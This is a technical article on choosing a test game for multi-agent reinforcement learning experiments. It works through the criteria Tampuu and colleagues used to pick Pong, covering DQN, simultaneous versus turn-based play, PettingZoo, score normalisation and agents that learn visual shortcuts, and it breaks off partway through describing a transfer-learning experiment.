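# Choosing a Test Game for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

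## What a test game is for, and the three criteria

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs that learn by trial and error while other programs learn in the same environment. Researchers run many of their experiments in games. A test game is a game in which they train and observe these programs, and their choice of game limits what they can conclude from the observations.

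Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) at the University of Tartu wanted to see whether two learning agents would move from competition to cooperation as their rewards changed. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they listed three criteria for the game they needed and chose *Pong*, the Atari game in which two paddles bat a ball across the screen. A researcher who ignores any of these criteria risks a particular wrong conclusion.

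### How one agent learns

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that picks a legal action at each time step of an Atari game, then receives a new screen image and a reward equal to the change in the score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Learning means adjusting the policy to make the total reward as high as possible. The algorithm usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

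Q-learning does this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. With accurate values the policy is trivial, since the agent just takes the action with the highest one. To get accurate values, the algorithm starts from arbitrary guesses and moves each guess towards a target,

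target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose a *Pong* paddle misses the ball and receives −1. The estimate for the last move before the miss falls, then the estimate for the move before that, and so on back to the point where the paddle could still have reached the ball.

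A table with one entry per situation is hopeless for a video game, because there are far too many possible screens. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which the company DeepMind introduced in 2013, puts a neural network in place of the table. The network takes in the last four screen images and outputs one Q-value for each action. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with some probability it takes a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
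2. It stores the situation, action, reward and next situation in a replay memory.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored experiences and adjusts the network towards their targets. The draws are random because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order can send the network into a feedback loop.

*Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the *Pong* study, also describes a second copy of the network that computes the targets. This copy changes only at periodic updates, which keeps the targets steady in between.

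Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games, using the same network design and settings throughout. It exceeded 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half of the 49. In every game, a single agent played alone or against opponents built into the game.

### Two learners in one game

The standard mathematical model for several learners is the Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) derives it from the single-agent model by making two changes. First, all players act simultaneously, and their combined actions determine the probability of each next state. Second, each player receives a separate reward. With only one player, the model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

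Researchers classify Markov games by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the rewards are partly opposed and partly shared. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses the same categories but calls the first two competitive and cooperative. *Pong* can take all three forms. Suppose a player receives −1 for conceding a point and ρ for scoring one. At ρ = +1, the game is zero-sum. At ρ = −1, it is common-payoff, since both players lose 1 whenever the ball goes out, whoever missed it. At ρ = −0.5, it is mixed-motive, since both players do best if the ball never goes out, but if it does, each is better off when the other misses.

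The Tartu group used the simplest method, independent learning, in which each paddle had its own DQN that treated the other paddle as part of the environment. This method has a known flaw. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies stay fixed but fails when they are learning. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) expresses the environment that a single agent faces as an average over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by their current policies. When those policies change, that environment changes too, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

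Independent learning is still attractive because nothing in the algorithm pushes the agents to cooperate. Yamaguchi calls it a "clean testbed" for that reason. Many other multi-agent methods give the learners a shared critic or a joint value function during training, so some of the cooperation comes from the design. In this literature, "emergent" cooperation or competition means behaviour that the agents learn from the rewards without anyone programming it. For example, no line of the *Pong* code makes a paddle return the ball gently. The term does not imply that the agents intend to cooperate or compete.

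Two paddles that learn by playing each other are also an example of self-play, which means training an agent against copies of itself or against another agent that learns alongside it. Scores in self-play are hard to interpret because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent's return is a property of the pair and does not measure either agent separately. In zero-sum *Pong*, two beginners playing each other average about zero, and so do two experts.

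### The Arcade Learning Environment in 2015, and the wording of the criteria

The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it on top of an existing emulator (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). It gives the agent a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, accepts 18 joystick actions and calculates the reward from the score. Its developers designed it for single agents, and one requirement for inclusion in their set of test games was a single-player mode.

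Three years later the ALE supported 61 games. Tampuu and colleagues counted "only a handful" with a two-player mode. The published DQN code could connect only one player to the emulator, so they rewrote it to send two actions and return two rewards. The screen needed no change because both players see all of it. There was no public multiplayer extension of the ALE until *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020).

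The criteria, slightly condensed, were these:

1. The game has a real-time two-player mode. *Breakout*, in which the players alternate, is the example of a poor fit.
2. DQN can play the game above human level in single-player mode. *Wizard of Wor* has a two-player mode, but it takes a lot of labyrinth navigation, which the DQN of 2015 could not master.
3. The game has a natural competitive mode, and a simple change of the reward function can switch it between competition and cooperation.

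In the original wording of the last item, the competitive mode is a requirement, but the switch is only something the group was also "interested in". The main text of the 2017 version leaves the switch out of its summary and lists three advantages of *Pong*: real-time play, DQN's skill at it, and readers' familiarity with it. The switch should still be a full criterion because the whole experiment depends on it.

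Their other reasons for choosing *Pong* were practical. Existing code supported it, agents learn it fairly quickly, and readers understand it at a glance. Learning speed mattered because each training run lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps, or 12.5 million steps, and the group tried nine values of ρ. A game that took longer to learn would have lengthened training for all nine.

Castro (2025) makes a good case for familiarity in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, arguing that reviewers can judge new work properly only if they understand its environment. Castro also values the Atari games because professional designers made them for people to enjoy, which keeps researchers from building an environment to suit their own methods. That protection is probably weaker for one hand-picked game than for the whole collection, because a researcher can look at several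 games and keep the one that favours the hypothesis. This is a good reason to write the criteria down first. The complaint that the ALE is "saturated", meaning that higher scores have become hard to obtain, hardly matters here because someone who studies incentives needs agents that already play well.

### The conclusion the experimenter wants to draw

The Tartu group wanted to be able to attribute changes in behaviour to changes in rewards. This requires a controlled experiment in which the rewards change but the rules, screen, controls, algorithm and length of training stay the same. If the paddles then play differently, as they did in *Pong*, the rewards are the natural explanation.

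Changing the rewards can also change the strength of the signal that the agents learn from. In the *Pong* scheme, the absolute values of the four possible rewards add up to 4 at ρ = +1 or −1 but only 2 at ρ = 0. In the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to make these totals equal. Otherwise, a difference in play might have come from weaker training rather than from a different incentive.

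Now suppose that the players alternate, as in *Breakout*, so neither can help or hinder the other. A researcher who trains two agents on the game, first with separate rewards and then with a shared one, may find no difference and wrongly conclude that incentives do not affect how learning agents treat each other. If both agents score well under the shared reward, the researcher may instead mistake their scores for evidence of cooperation. Players may also fail to interact when they play at the same time. Black and colleagues left *Freeway* out of their multiplayer collection because its two players do not affect each other.

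Lack of skill is harder to spot. Rallies in *Pong* are short when the agents are untrained and almost never hit the ball, but also when a skilled player keeps putting the ball past its opponent. If agents with a cooperative reward produce short rallies, a researcher who does not know whether they can play cannot tell whether they failed to cooperate or failed to hit the ball. Their scores against each other will not show whether they can play, for the reason Garrido-Merchán gives. The obvious outside evidence is a record of good single-player results.

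When Black and colleagues trained agents by self-play on their new two-player games, the agents for *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor* did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random. They suggested that mixed motives caused this, because the agents may have concentrated on fighting each other and become cautious, so that both collected less. That may well be right, but the Tartu group had ruled out *Wizard of Wor* because DQN could not find its way through the labyrinth, so poor navigation could also explain the low score in that game.

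The same confusion also occurs outside Atari. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed, and treats failures caused by incompetence separately. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten copies of a language model to work on tasks that required them to share information, and compared the results with those of a scripted policy that played perfectly. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the scripted policy's performance, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general capability and performance on the shared task were almost unrelated (r = 0.16). Eight models is a small sample, but the gap between o3 and o3-mini is large enough to show that general ability is a poor substitute for testing each part of the task directly. GPT-5-mini, for example, handled its own submissions efficiently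 but answered only 45% of the requests it received.

Agents that can play the game and have every reason to cooperate may still fail to do so. Garrido-Merchán works through a common-payoff game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they get 10 each; if both choose the second, 6; and if both choose the third, 4. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they each lose 20, and if only one chooses the third, both get 0. Early in training the partner acts more or less at random, so the first action averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, the second about −4.7, and the third about +1.3. Independent Q-learners therefore settle on the third action and get 4 instead of 10. Skill in single-player mode would not have prevented this. The skill criterion therefore rules out one explanation for a failure to cooperate, but the researcher still has to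 consider poor coordination as well as the incentives.

If the rewards of a game are fixed, the researcher has to compare how agents behave in a competitive game and in a separate cooperative one. The two games will also differ in speed, layout, controls and difficulty, and any of these might account for the result. Yamaguchi shows how much such details can matter. Groups of agents had to reach a single goal square on a grid, and the rewards were always a small penalty for each step and +1 on arrival. The rate at which every agent arrived was high on small, sparsely filled grids. It fell towards zero as the grids filled up, and at a given density it also fell as the grids got larger. (On every grid, the agents shared one network and one replay memory, so they were independent only in a loose sense.) If one of these grids had been labelled a "cooperative game" and another a "competitive game",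 the difference would have looked like an effect of incentives.

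## Criterion one: both players act at the same time

Tampuu and colleagues asked for a "real-time two-player mode". That can mean three things:

- No alternating turns. Both players are in the game throughout, unlike in *Breakout*, where one waits while the other plays.
- Simultaneous choice. Within each time step, every player picks an action without seeing what the others pick in that step.
- A running clock. The game carries on while an agent is still computing its move.

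The 2015 criterion explicitly required only that players not alternate turns. Choices were simultaneous because the modified emulator took one action from each agent at every step. The game did not run in real time, since an emulator of this kind pauses until the program sends the next actions, however long that takes. The sample code that Black and colleagues published with their multiplayer extension works the same way. It computes the first player's action, then the second player's, before passing both to the emulator.

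### Simultaneous and turn-based Markov games

A two-player Markov game has a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and both players' actions, and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂, s′) for each player i. In a slightly more general version, each player receives an observation that may leave out part of the state. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) describes this version as the model that researchers in this field use most.

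A turn-based game is a special case. Let τ(s) be the player whose turn it is in state s. Then

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = P(s′ | s, a_τ(s)),

and the rewards likewise depend only on that player's action. The other player may still send an action, but it has no effect. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, the paper that introduced a software library of the same name, point out that programmers who fit chess into simultaneous software have to keep sending such dummy actions for the player who is not moving.

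Simultaneous and sequential play differ in what each player knows when choosing. In simultaneous rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. If the second player sees the first player's choice, the second player can win every round, which raises the value of the game for that player from 0 to +1.

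This also affects which algorithms are suitable. Apart from exploratory moves, a DQN agent always takes the same action in a given situation. That is good enough in a zero-sum turn-based game where both players see the whole position, but it can be a weakness in a simultaneous game because an opponent may learn to predict the agent's action.

Turn-taking can also make cooperation much easier. In the three-action common-payoff game described earlier, two players who choose simultaneously may avoid the first action, which could earn them 10 each, because they lose 20 each if one picks it and the other picks the second. If the second player can see the first player's choice, the best reply is to match it, which earns each player 10 for the first action, 6 for the second and 4 for the third. Once the second player has learned these replies, a first player who keeps exploring will find that the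 first action has the highest payoff. Turn-taking removes the coordination problem without changing the payoffs, so a researcher who compared a simultaneous game with a turn-based one could easily mistake its effect for a difference in the agents' incentives.

### PettingZoo's agent-by-agent cycle

PettingZoo gives many multi-agent games, including the multiplayer Atari games, a common interface. By default, each agent in turn receives an updated observation and acts, a process Terry and colleagues call the agent environment cycle. The cycle can also represent games in which players act simultaneously, and the interface's documentation page, *AEC API*, gives rock-paper-scissors as an example.

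Terry and colleagues prove that any simultaneous game with N players can be played in turns if the actions are stored until everyone has moved. They enlarge the state so that it has a slot for each player's action. When a player moves, the action goes into that player's slot and nothing else changes. Observations depend only on the original part of the state, so no player can see the slots. After all N players have moved, the environment takes one further step, which applies the transition function once to the stored actions. These N + 1 steps give the same probabilities, observations and rewards as one step of the simultaneous game.

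For two *Pong* paddles, this takes three steps. The left agent chooses "up", and the program stores it. The right agent sees the same screen the left agent saw and chooses "down". Then both paddles and the ball move.

PettingZoo's code for converting simultaneous games to the cycle stores each action, advances the game only after the last agent has acted, and leaves the observations unchanged until then. PettingZoo's *Parallel API*, the page for the simultaneous interface, describes the result as sequential turns "with observations only from the previous cycle". Conversion in the other direction is not always safe because, according to PettingZoo, it assumes that every active agent moves in order and that no observation changes before the end of the cycle. Chess breaks the second condition, since Black has to see White's move.

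### Bugs from the wrong model

Terry and colleagues designed the cycle partly because they had found errors in popular multi-agent games. They attribute these errors to treating everything in a program as if it happened at once, when the program runs one line at a time.

In the grid game *Cleanup*, agents collect apples for reward, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river. An agent cleans by firing a beam that stops at the first dirty tile. One open-source version accepted all the agents' actions together but carried them out in a fixed order. Suppose two agents fire at a near and a far dirty tile. In one arrangement, the first agent's beam cleans the near tile, so the second agent's beam passes over it and cleans the far one. If the agents' labels are swapped, but their positions and actions stay the same, the far tile stays dirty. The bug went unnoticed for years. It is a problem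 for a game about cooperation because an agent's place in the order may make it appear to contribute more to the common good.

Terry and colleagues favour letting the agents act in sequence and giving each one a fresh observation. This fixes the mismatch between what an agent observes and the actual state of the game, but it also makes a simultaneous game turn-based, so it does not suit a researcher who needs simultaneous choice. That researcher should keep the actions hidden and settle conflicts by a rule that ignores the order of the agents. The *Cleanup* code already used such a rule when two agents tried to enter the same square, picking one at random.

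Their other case is *Pursuit*, in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 randomly moving evaders, and each pursuer that helps with a capture receives a reward of 5. The pursuers moved first, then the evaders, and the program checked for captures only after both had moved, so an evader that the pursuers had just surrounded could still get away. Swapping two lines of code removed this randomness. Average reward then rose by 22% with Ape-X DQN, a distributed relative of DQN, and by 16% with PPO, another common learning algorithm. Calling the old order a bug is perhaps too strong, since Terry and colleagues accept that letting the evaders move second is a legitimate way to make the game harder. Some of the gain may come from counting captures that the old order missed, and not from better learning.

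### Frame skipping

An Atari game produces 60 frames per second, but most programs use frame skipping, in which the agent sees and acts on every *k*-th frame and repeats that action in between. The *Pong* agents used *k* = 4, so each made 60/4 = 15 decisions per second, or one every 67 milliseconds. At that rate, an epoch of 250,000 time steps is about 4.6 hours of play, and a full training run of 12.5 million steps is about 9.6 days.

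PettingZoo's *Atari* documentation page also uses a frame skip of four in its example and describes the trade-off as "faster processing and less control". Having less control can affect the behaviour being studied. Some of the cooperative *Pong* agents learned to keep both paddles at the top edge and hit the ball straight across, and Tampuu and colleagues thought that acting only on every fourth frame made this position harder to reach.

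Play stays simultaneous under frame skipping as long as both agents choose on the same frames, because neither can respond to the other's choice until the next decision. If one agent chose on frames 0, 4, 8 and the other on frames 2, 6, 10, each would see the start of the other's move before choosing its own, and the game would be partly turn-based. Giving the two agents different skips has the same effect.

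Skipped frames can also hide a player. To save work, the console sometimes drew a moving object only on every second frame, as with the knights in *Joust*, or every third, as in *Wizard of Wor*. An agent that looks at every fourth frame might see a knight always or never, depending on where it starts counting. The usual remedy is to combine each frame with the one before it, taking the brighter value of each pixel, which is enough for *Joust*. An object drawn on every third frame will still be missing from a third of the combined images, but an agent that receives the last four together will always have it in at least one.

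### When the game does not wait

The *Pong* agents made 15 decisions per second of game time, but they had as much computing time as they needed for each decision. A researcher can therefore put a very slow agent, such as a large language model that writes out its reasoning, into a "real-time" Atari game without penalty. This is useful for studying how rewards affect cooperation, because differences in computing speed cannot affect the result.

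Having the game wait for the agents' actions is a drawback if the question is how agents behave under time pressure. To study that, the game has to advance on a clock, and the researcher must decide whether the program repeats the last action or does nothing when no new action has arrived. At *Pong*'s rate, an agent that took two seconds to choose would miss 30 decisions. Meanwhile, its paddle would keep moving or stand still based on where the ball had been before the delay.

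If the game runs on a clock instead of waiting for both agents to act, it partly measures their speed. The same policy will play better on a faster computer, and the quicker agent can react to moves that the slower one has not yet seen. A short rally might then mean that the agents were competing, that they could not play, or that one of them reacted too late. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing how the same agents play in a version that waits. A clock also slows training. Nine *Pong* runs at the console's own speed, one after another, would take about 87 days.

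### Board games behind a joystick, and cartridges with several modes

*Othello* and *Video Checkers*, both in the multiplayer Atari collection, are turn-based games, even though the software accepts an action from both players at every step. In *Othello*, according to the Arcade Learning Environment documentation, a player moves a cursor to a square and presses fire, and the controls are "fairly sticky", so an action must be repeated for some time before it registers. The opponent cannot place a piece during that turn.

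An agent that learns such a game through the emulator has the disadvantages of both forms. Much of its stored experience comes from steps in which it could do nothing useful, and the many steps in each turn delay later rewards. If a turn takes 30 steps and γ is 0.99, a reward ten turns later counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5% of its full value. If each turn were one step, it would count for about 90%. For a researcher who wants a board game, a version in which one action is one move is a better choice. PettingZoo has chess, Go and checkers in that form.

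Turn-taking also lets a player stall the game. Black and colleagues found that one player could stall *Othello*, *Video Checkers*, *Tennis* and *Double Dunk* indefinitely by not acting, so they made a player who stalls for several hundred frames (300 frames is five seconds) lose the game. This penalty is sensible, but it was not in the original games, and a researcher who later changes the rewards has to decide whether to keep it. *Pong* has a small element of turn-taking too, because the player who has just scored must press fire to serve the ball. When both agents lost a point each time the ball went out, they learned to delay the serve.

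*Space Invaders* shows why the title of a game is not enough to go on. The cartridge has 112 numbered games, of which the first 16 are for one player. Arcade History's *Space Invaders* describes the rest:

| Games | What the two players do | Simultaneous? |
|---|---|---|
| 17–32 | Take whole turns, each against a separate set of invaders | No |
| 33–48 | Move and fire freely, each with a cannon | Yes |
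| 49–64 | Move freely but fire alternately | Partly |
| 65–80 | Share a cannon: one moves it left, the other right, and either can fire | Yes |
| 81–96 | Share a cannon: control changes hands after each shot | No |
| 97–112 | Share a cannon: one moves it, the other fires | Yes |

Games 17–32 have the same fault as *Breakout*. Games 49–64 have their own rule against stalling, under which a cannon fires automatically if its player waits too long. Black and colleagues describe a version in which both ships shoot at once and the game ends after three combined lives, which matches Games 33–48.

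### When turn-based play is good enough

Tampuu and colleagues were right to call alternating games "less suitable" rather than unsuitable. *Breakout* is a poor choice mainly because the players do not affect each other. Chess players also alternate, but every move changes what the opponent can do. A researcher could give two chess programs a shared reward and learn something from how they played.

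Turn-based play is better for studying how agents respond to what others have done, such as whether an agent returns a favour. Each agent replies to a move it has seen, and it is easier to trace an outcome to the action that caused it. Turn-based play also suits slow agents. It is the wrong choice for studying whether agents can coordinate without seeing each other's choices, because it reveals those choices. For the Tartu group's question, simultaneous play was probably convenient rather than necessary. It gave both DQN agents something useful to do at nearly every step, and the interaction between the paddles provided the rest of what the study needed.

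### Checking a game

A researcher can check a candidate in an afternoon.

1. Read the manual. For each numbered variation, note whether the players alternate, what they alternate at (whole turns, shots or moves), and whether an idle player can hold up the game.
2. Load the mode and watch it. The multiplayer interface lists the modes available for a given number of players. Black and colleagues brought its numbering closer to the manuals, but their modes for *Maze Craze* start at 0, while the printed list for *Space Invaders* starts at 1. A number copied from a manual may therefore load the wrong variation. Console switches matter as well: in *Video Checkers*, where Game 10 is the two-player game, MobyGames' *Video Checkers* lists a switch that decides which player starts.
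3. Change one action and compare. The console is deterministic, so the same start and the same actions always produce the same screens, provided that the researcher turns off any random repetition of actions. Replay a recorded game up to some step, then continue it twice, changing only the first player's action. See whether the second player's next observation differs. Do the same with the players swapped, and repeat at many points in the game.

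In a *Pong* rally, either player's action should make a difference at almost every step. In a game with alternating turns, only one player's action will matter at a time. This lasts for a few seconds in *Othello* and for a whole turn in *Breakout*. Where the controls are sticky, the researcher should hold the changed action for several steps before comparing. In PettingZoo's cycle, the researcher should also check that the second player's observation stays the same between the first player's action and the second player's own.

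A difference on the screen is necessary but not sufficient. *Freeway* would pass that test because both players appear in the same picture, although neither affects the other. The researcher should therefore run the two continuations for several more seconds, keeping the second player's actions identical, and compare the second player's rewards. If these never differ, whatever the first player does, the game is effectively two single-player games on one screen.

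## Criterion two: a single agent can already play the game well

In 2015, Tampuu and colleagues required a game that DQN could play above human level. This was easy to check because DeepMind had just published DQN's scores on 49 Atari games alongside those of a human player and a random player. *Pong* met the requirement, but *Wizard of Wor*, a shooting game, did not, which the group attributed to its labyrinth.

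### Human-normalised scores

A point in *Pong* is worth far more than a point in *Wizard of Wor*, so raw scores cannot be compared between games. The usual solution is the human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

An agent at 0% plays as well as a random player, and an agent at 100% plays as well as the human. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints the scores needed for this. In *Pong*, the random player averaged −20.7, the human 9.3 and DQN 18.9, which gives

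(18.9 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 39.6 / 30 = 132%.

In *Wizard of Wor*, the three averages were 563.5, 4,756.5 and 3,393.3:

(3,393.3 − 563.5) / (4,756.5 − 563.5) = 2,829.8 / 4,193 = 67%.

The table gives the results for seven games that also have a two-player mode. Double DQN is a corrected version of DQN from the same paper.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | DQN, normalised | Double DQN, normalised |
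|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% | 1,943% |
| *Tennis* | −23.8 | −8.9 | −2.5 | 143% | 171% |
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% | 139% |
| *Space Invaders* | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% | 200% |
| *Ice Hockey* | −11.2 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 79% | 73% |
| *Wizard of Wor* | 564 | 4,757 | 3,393 | 67% | 111% |
| *Double Dunk* | −18.6 | −15.5 | −18.1 | 17% | 397% |

DQN passed the bar in the first four. The percentages can mislead when the human was barely better than the random player. In *Double Dunk*, a basketball game, only 3.1 points separate the two, so Double DQN reached 397% with a losing average score of −6.3. A *Pong* match ends at 21 points, so no agent can get above 139%. The human baseline also varies between papers. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists a human score of 14.6 for *Pong*, which would lower DQN's 132% to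 112%.

### Was the labyrinth to blame?

The 67% for *Wizard of Wor* overstates how well DQN plays. In that test, each game began at the normal starting point, after up to 30 idle actions, and lasted up to five minutes. Because the console is deterministic, an agent can do well partly by memorising a sequence of moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* also reports a harder test, in which games began from 100 positions in a human expert's play and lasted up to 30 minutes. DQN's normalised score fell to 102% in *Pong* and to −15% in *Wizard of Wor*, which is worse than random play.

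The maze is probably only part of the reason. DQN's training on *Wizard of Wor* was also unstable: its value estimates shot up while its scores fell. This happens because DQN's learning target uses the highest action-value estimate, which is likely to be too high when the estimates contain errors. If *m* actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.5 for three actions and 0.82 for ten, the number available in *Wizard of Wor*.

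Double DQN picks the action with one copy of the network and estimates its value with the other, so an error in one copy does less damage. With DQN's network and settings otherwise unchanged, this raised the *Wizard of Wor* score from 67% to 111%. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Gorila, a version of DQN that runs on many machines at once, scored 10,431 from the human starting positions, against 246 for ordinary DQN. Neither method added anything designed for navigating mazes. Mazes were nonetheless a real weakness at the time, and in *Ms. Pac-Man* DQN reached 13% and Double DQN 19%. The Tartu group was right to reject *Wizard of Wor* for the DQN it had, but it only partly explained why that DQN played the game badly.

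### How far the bar has moved

Dueling networks, which estimate the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action, scored 7,855 points in *Wizard of Wor*, or 174%. Combined with a replay memory that favours the most informative experiences, they scored 12,352, or 281%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) credits agents from 2020 with superhuman scores in every Atari game. Read literally, the criterion therefore no longer excludes any Atari game with a single-player mode.

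A single-agent test is still useful for checking whether the researcher's own algorithm can play the game, because one algorithm can outscore another in one game and trail it in the next. A3C, the method introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains many copies of an agent in parallel. From human starting positions, it scored 18,082 in *Wizard of Wor*, more than 70 times DQN's score, but only 10.7 in *Pong*, where DQN scored 16.2.

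Training time matters too. Double DQN's published scores come from the best policy found during 50 million steps of training, while the Tartu agents trained for 12.5 million steps. A published score shows what an algorithm can eventually learn, so the researcher still has to test the algorithm after the amount of training planned for the experiment.

### Winning at *Pong* without watching the ball

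A more serious problem is that an agent may get a high score without the skill the researcher has in mind. *Pong* is the best-documented case.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes an A3C agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. It often won with a "kill shot", a return that the opponent could not reach. To see what the agent relied on, the researchers blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much its preferences among the actions changed. While the agent was lining up a shot, blurring its paddle had a clear effect, but blurring the ball had very little. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this one, fully predictable opponent.

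Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a different shortcut in *Pong*. The built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%, and an agent can tell where the ball is by looking at that paddle. The group noticed this because some of its agents chose their actions with a readable decision tree, which compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

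They then made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Scores dropped to the level of random play, both for the decision-tree agents and for ordinary deep networks, which could no longer return the ball. When the researchers removed the opponent from the decision-tree agents' inputs, those agents learned to play both versions of the game. The ball was therefore enough to guide them, but the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

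Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decisions, had not revealed the problem. For the deep networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they should. Changing the game and observing how the agent plays is a better test.

The networks might fail on a screen with one paddle simply because it is unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues used a version that largely avoids this problem, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. IMPALA, an algorithm for training on many machines, fell only from 9 to 6, so some agents depend on the shortcut much less than others.

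In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) wrote their own *Pong* and trained small networks against two scripted paddles. The first always followed the ball, as the Atari opponent does. The second followed the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. Agents often won with the full 21 points against the first paddle after about 6,000 rounds of training, but they never scored above 15 against the second, even after 10,000 rounds.

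Agents trained against the constant tracker seemed to learn better, but they did no better than random play when they faced the partial tracker or a human. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the ball was too hard to see, so they enlarged it from 2 pixels to 6 and trained against the partial tracker again. This agent outperformed all the others and could compete with a human. Making the intended cue easier to see is a simple remedy, and it fits the suspicion about the flickering ball.

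### Agents that fail when the game gets easier

The same happens in games other than *Pong*. Blüml and colleagues took agents trained on the original Atari games and tested them, without further training, on altered versions, most of them meant to be easier. When they stopped all the cars in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0. In *Boxing*, they changed only the colour of the agent's own boxer, and DQN's score fell from 92 to −2. Even IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison.

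More than 120 people played the same 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 games, including *Pong*, and fell in two. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but it cannot explain why the agents' performance dropped so sharply.

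*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops in score when PPO agents trained on 15 rewritten Atari games played modified versions of them. *JAXtari* also warns that some modifications change a game's difficulty or the best way to play it, so a lower score does not always mean the agent had learned a shortcut.

The Tartu group's agents learned from scratch against each other, so none of them had to cope with a sudden change of opponent. For a study like this, the shortcut undermines only the inference from DQN's score of 18.9 that DQN can learn to track a ball. The group had more direct evidence that it can, because the paired agents began by missing every ball and ended up exchanging several hits per point.

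Shortcuts could still make the results of such an experiment misleading. Suppose one agent has learned to judge the ball's position from the other's paddle. If a change in the rewards leads the second agent to stop following the ball all the time, the first will miss more often. Rallies would get shorter because the first agent had lost a cue, but this would look like an effect of the new incentives. Hiding each agent's paddle from the other in a few test games would show whether either agent relies on this shortcut.

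### Does single-player skill carry over?

An agent that reliably beats the built-in opponent in *Pong* can still lose badly to a better one. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) trained a standard DQN agent against the built-in paddle for 45 million steps. It trained other agents by self-play, either against a randomly chosen version from the agent's five most recent saves (a "pool") or in a "chain", where each new agent trained against its predecessor until it was winning comfortably.

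The self-play agents then played ten matches each against the standard agent. Their average scores ranged from 15.1 to 20.4, out of a possible 21. The first agent in the chain had trained against the standard agent, which makes the chain results less surprising. The pool agents had not trained against it, and one of them still averaged 18.2 after only half a million training steps.

The researchers also tested what the networks had learned about the ball by fitting a linear model that used the activity in a network's last layer to predict where the ball would arrive on the agent's side. The model explained 41% of the variation for the standard agent, 55% for the pool agent and 57% for the chain agent. The standard agent's network therefore contained some information about the ball's path, but less than the other two.

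Single-player training may still be a good starting point for two-player training. Saadat and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer*, tested this in ten Atari environments, two of which were versions of the same game. Their agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a Double DQN agent on the single-player game for 10 million steps.
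2. Copy its network into the two-player game, freeze the first two layers and continue training for 20,000 episodes. The opponent is a past copy of the agent, updated every 50,000 steps.
3. Compare it with an agent that had the same two-player training but started from scratch, using five random seeds for each.

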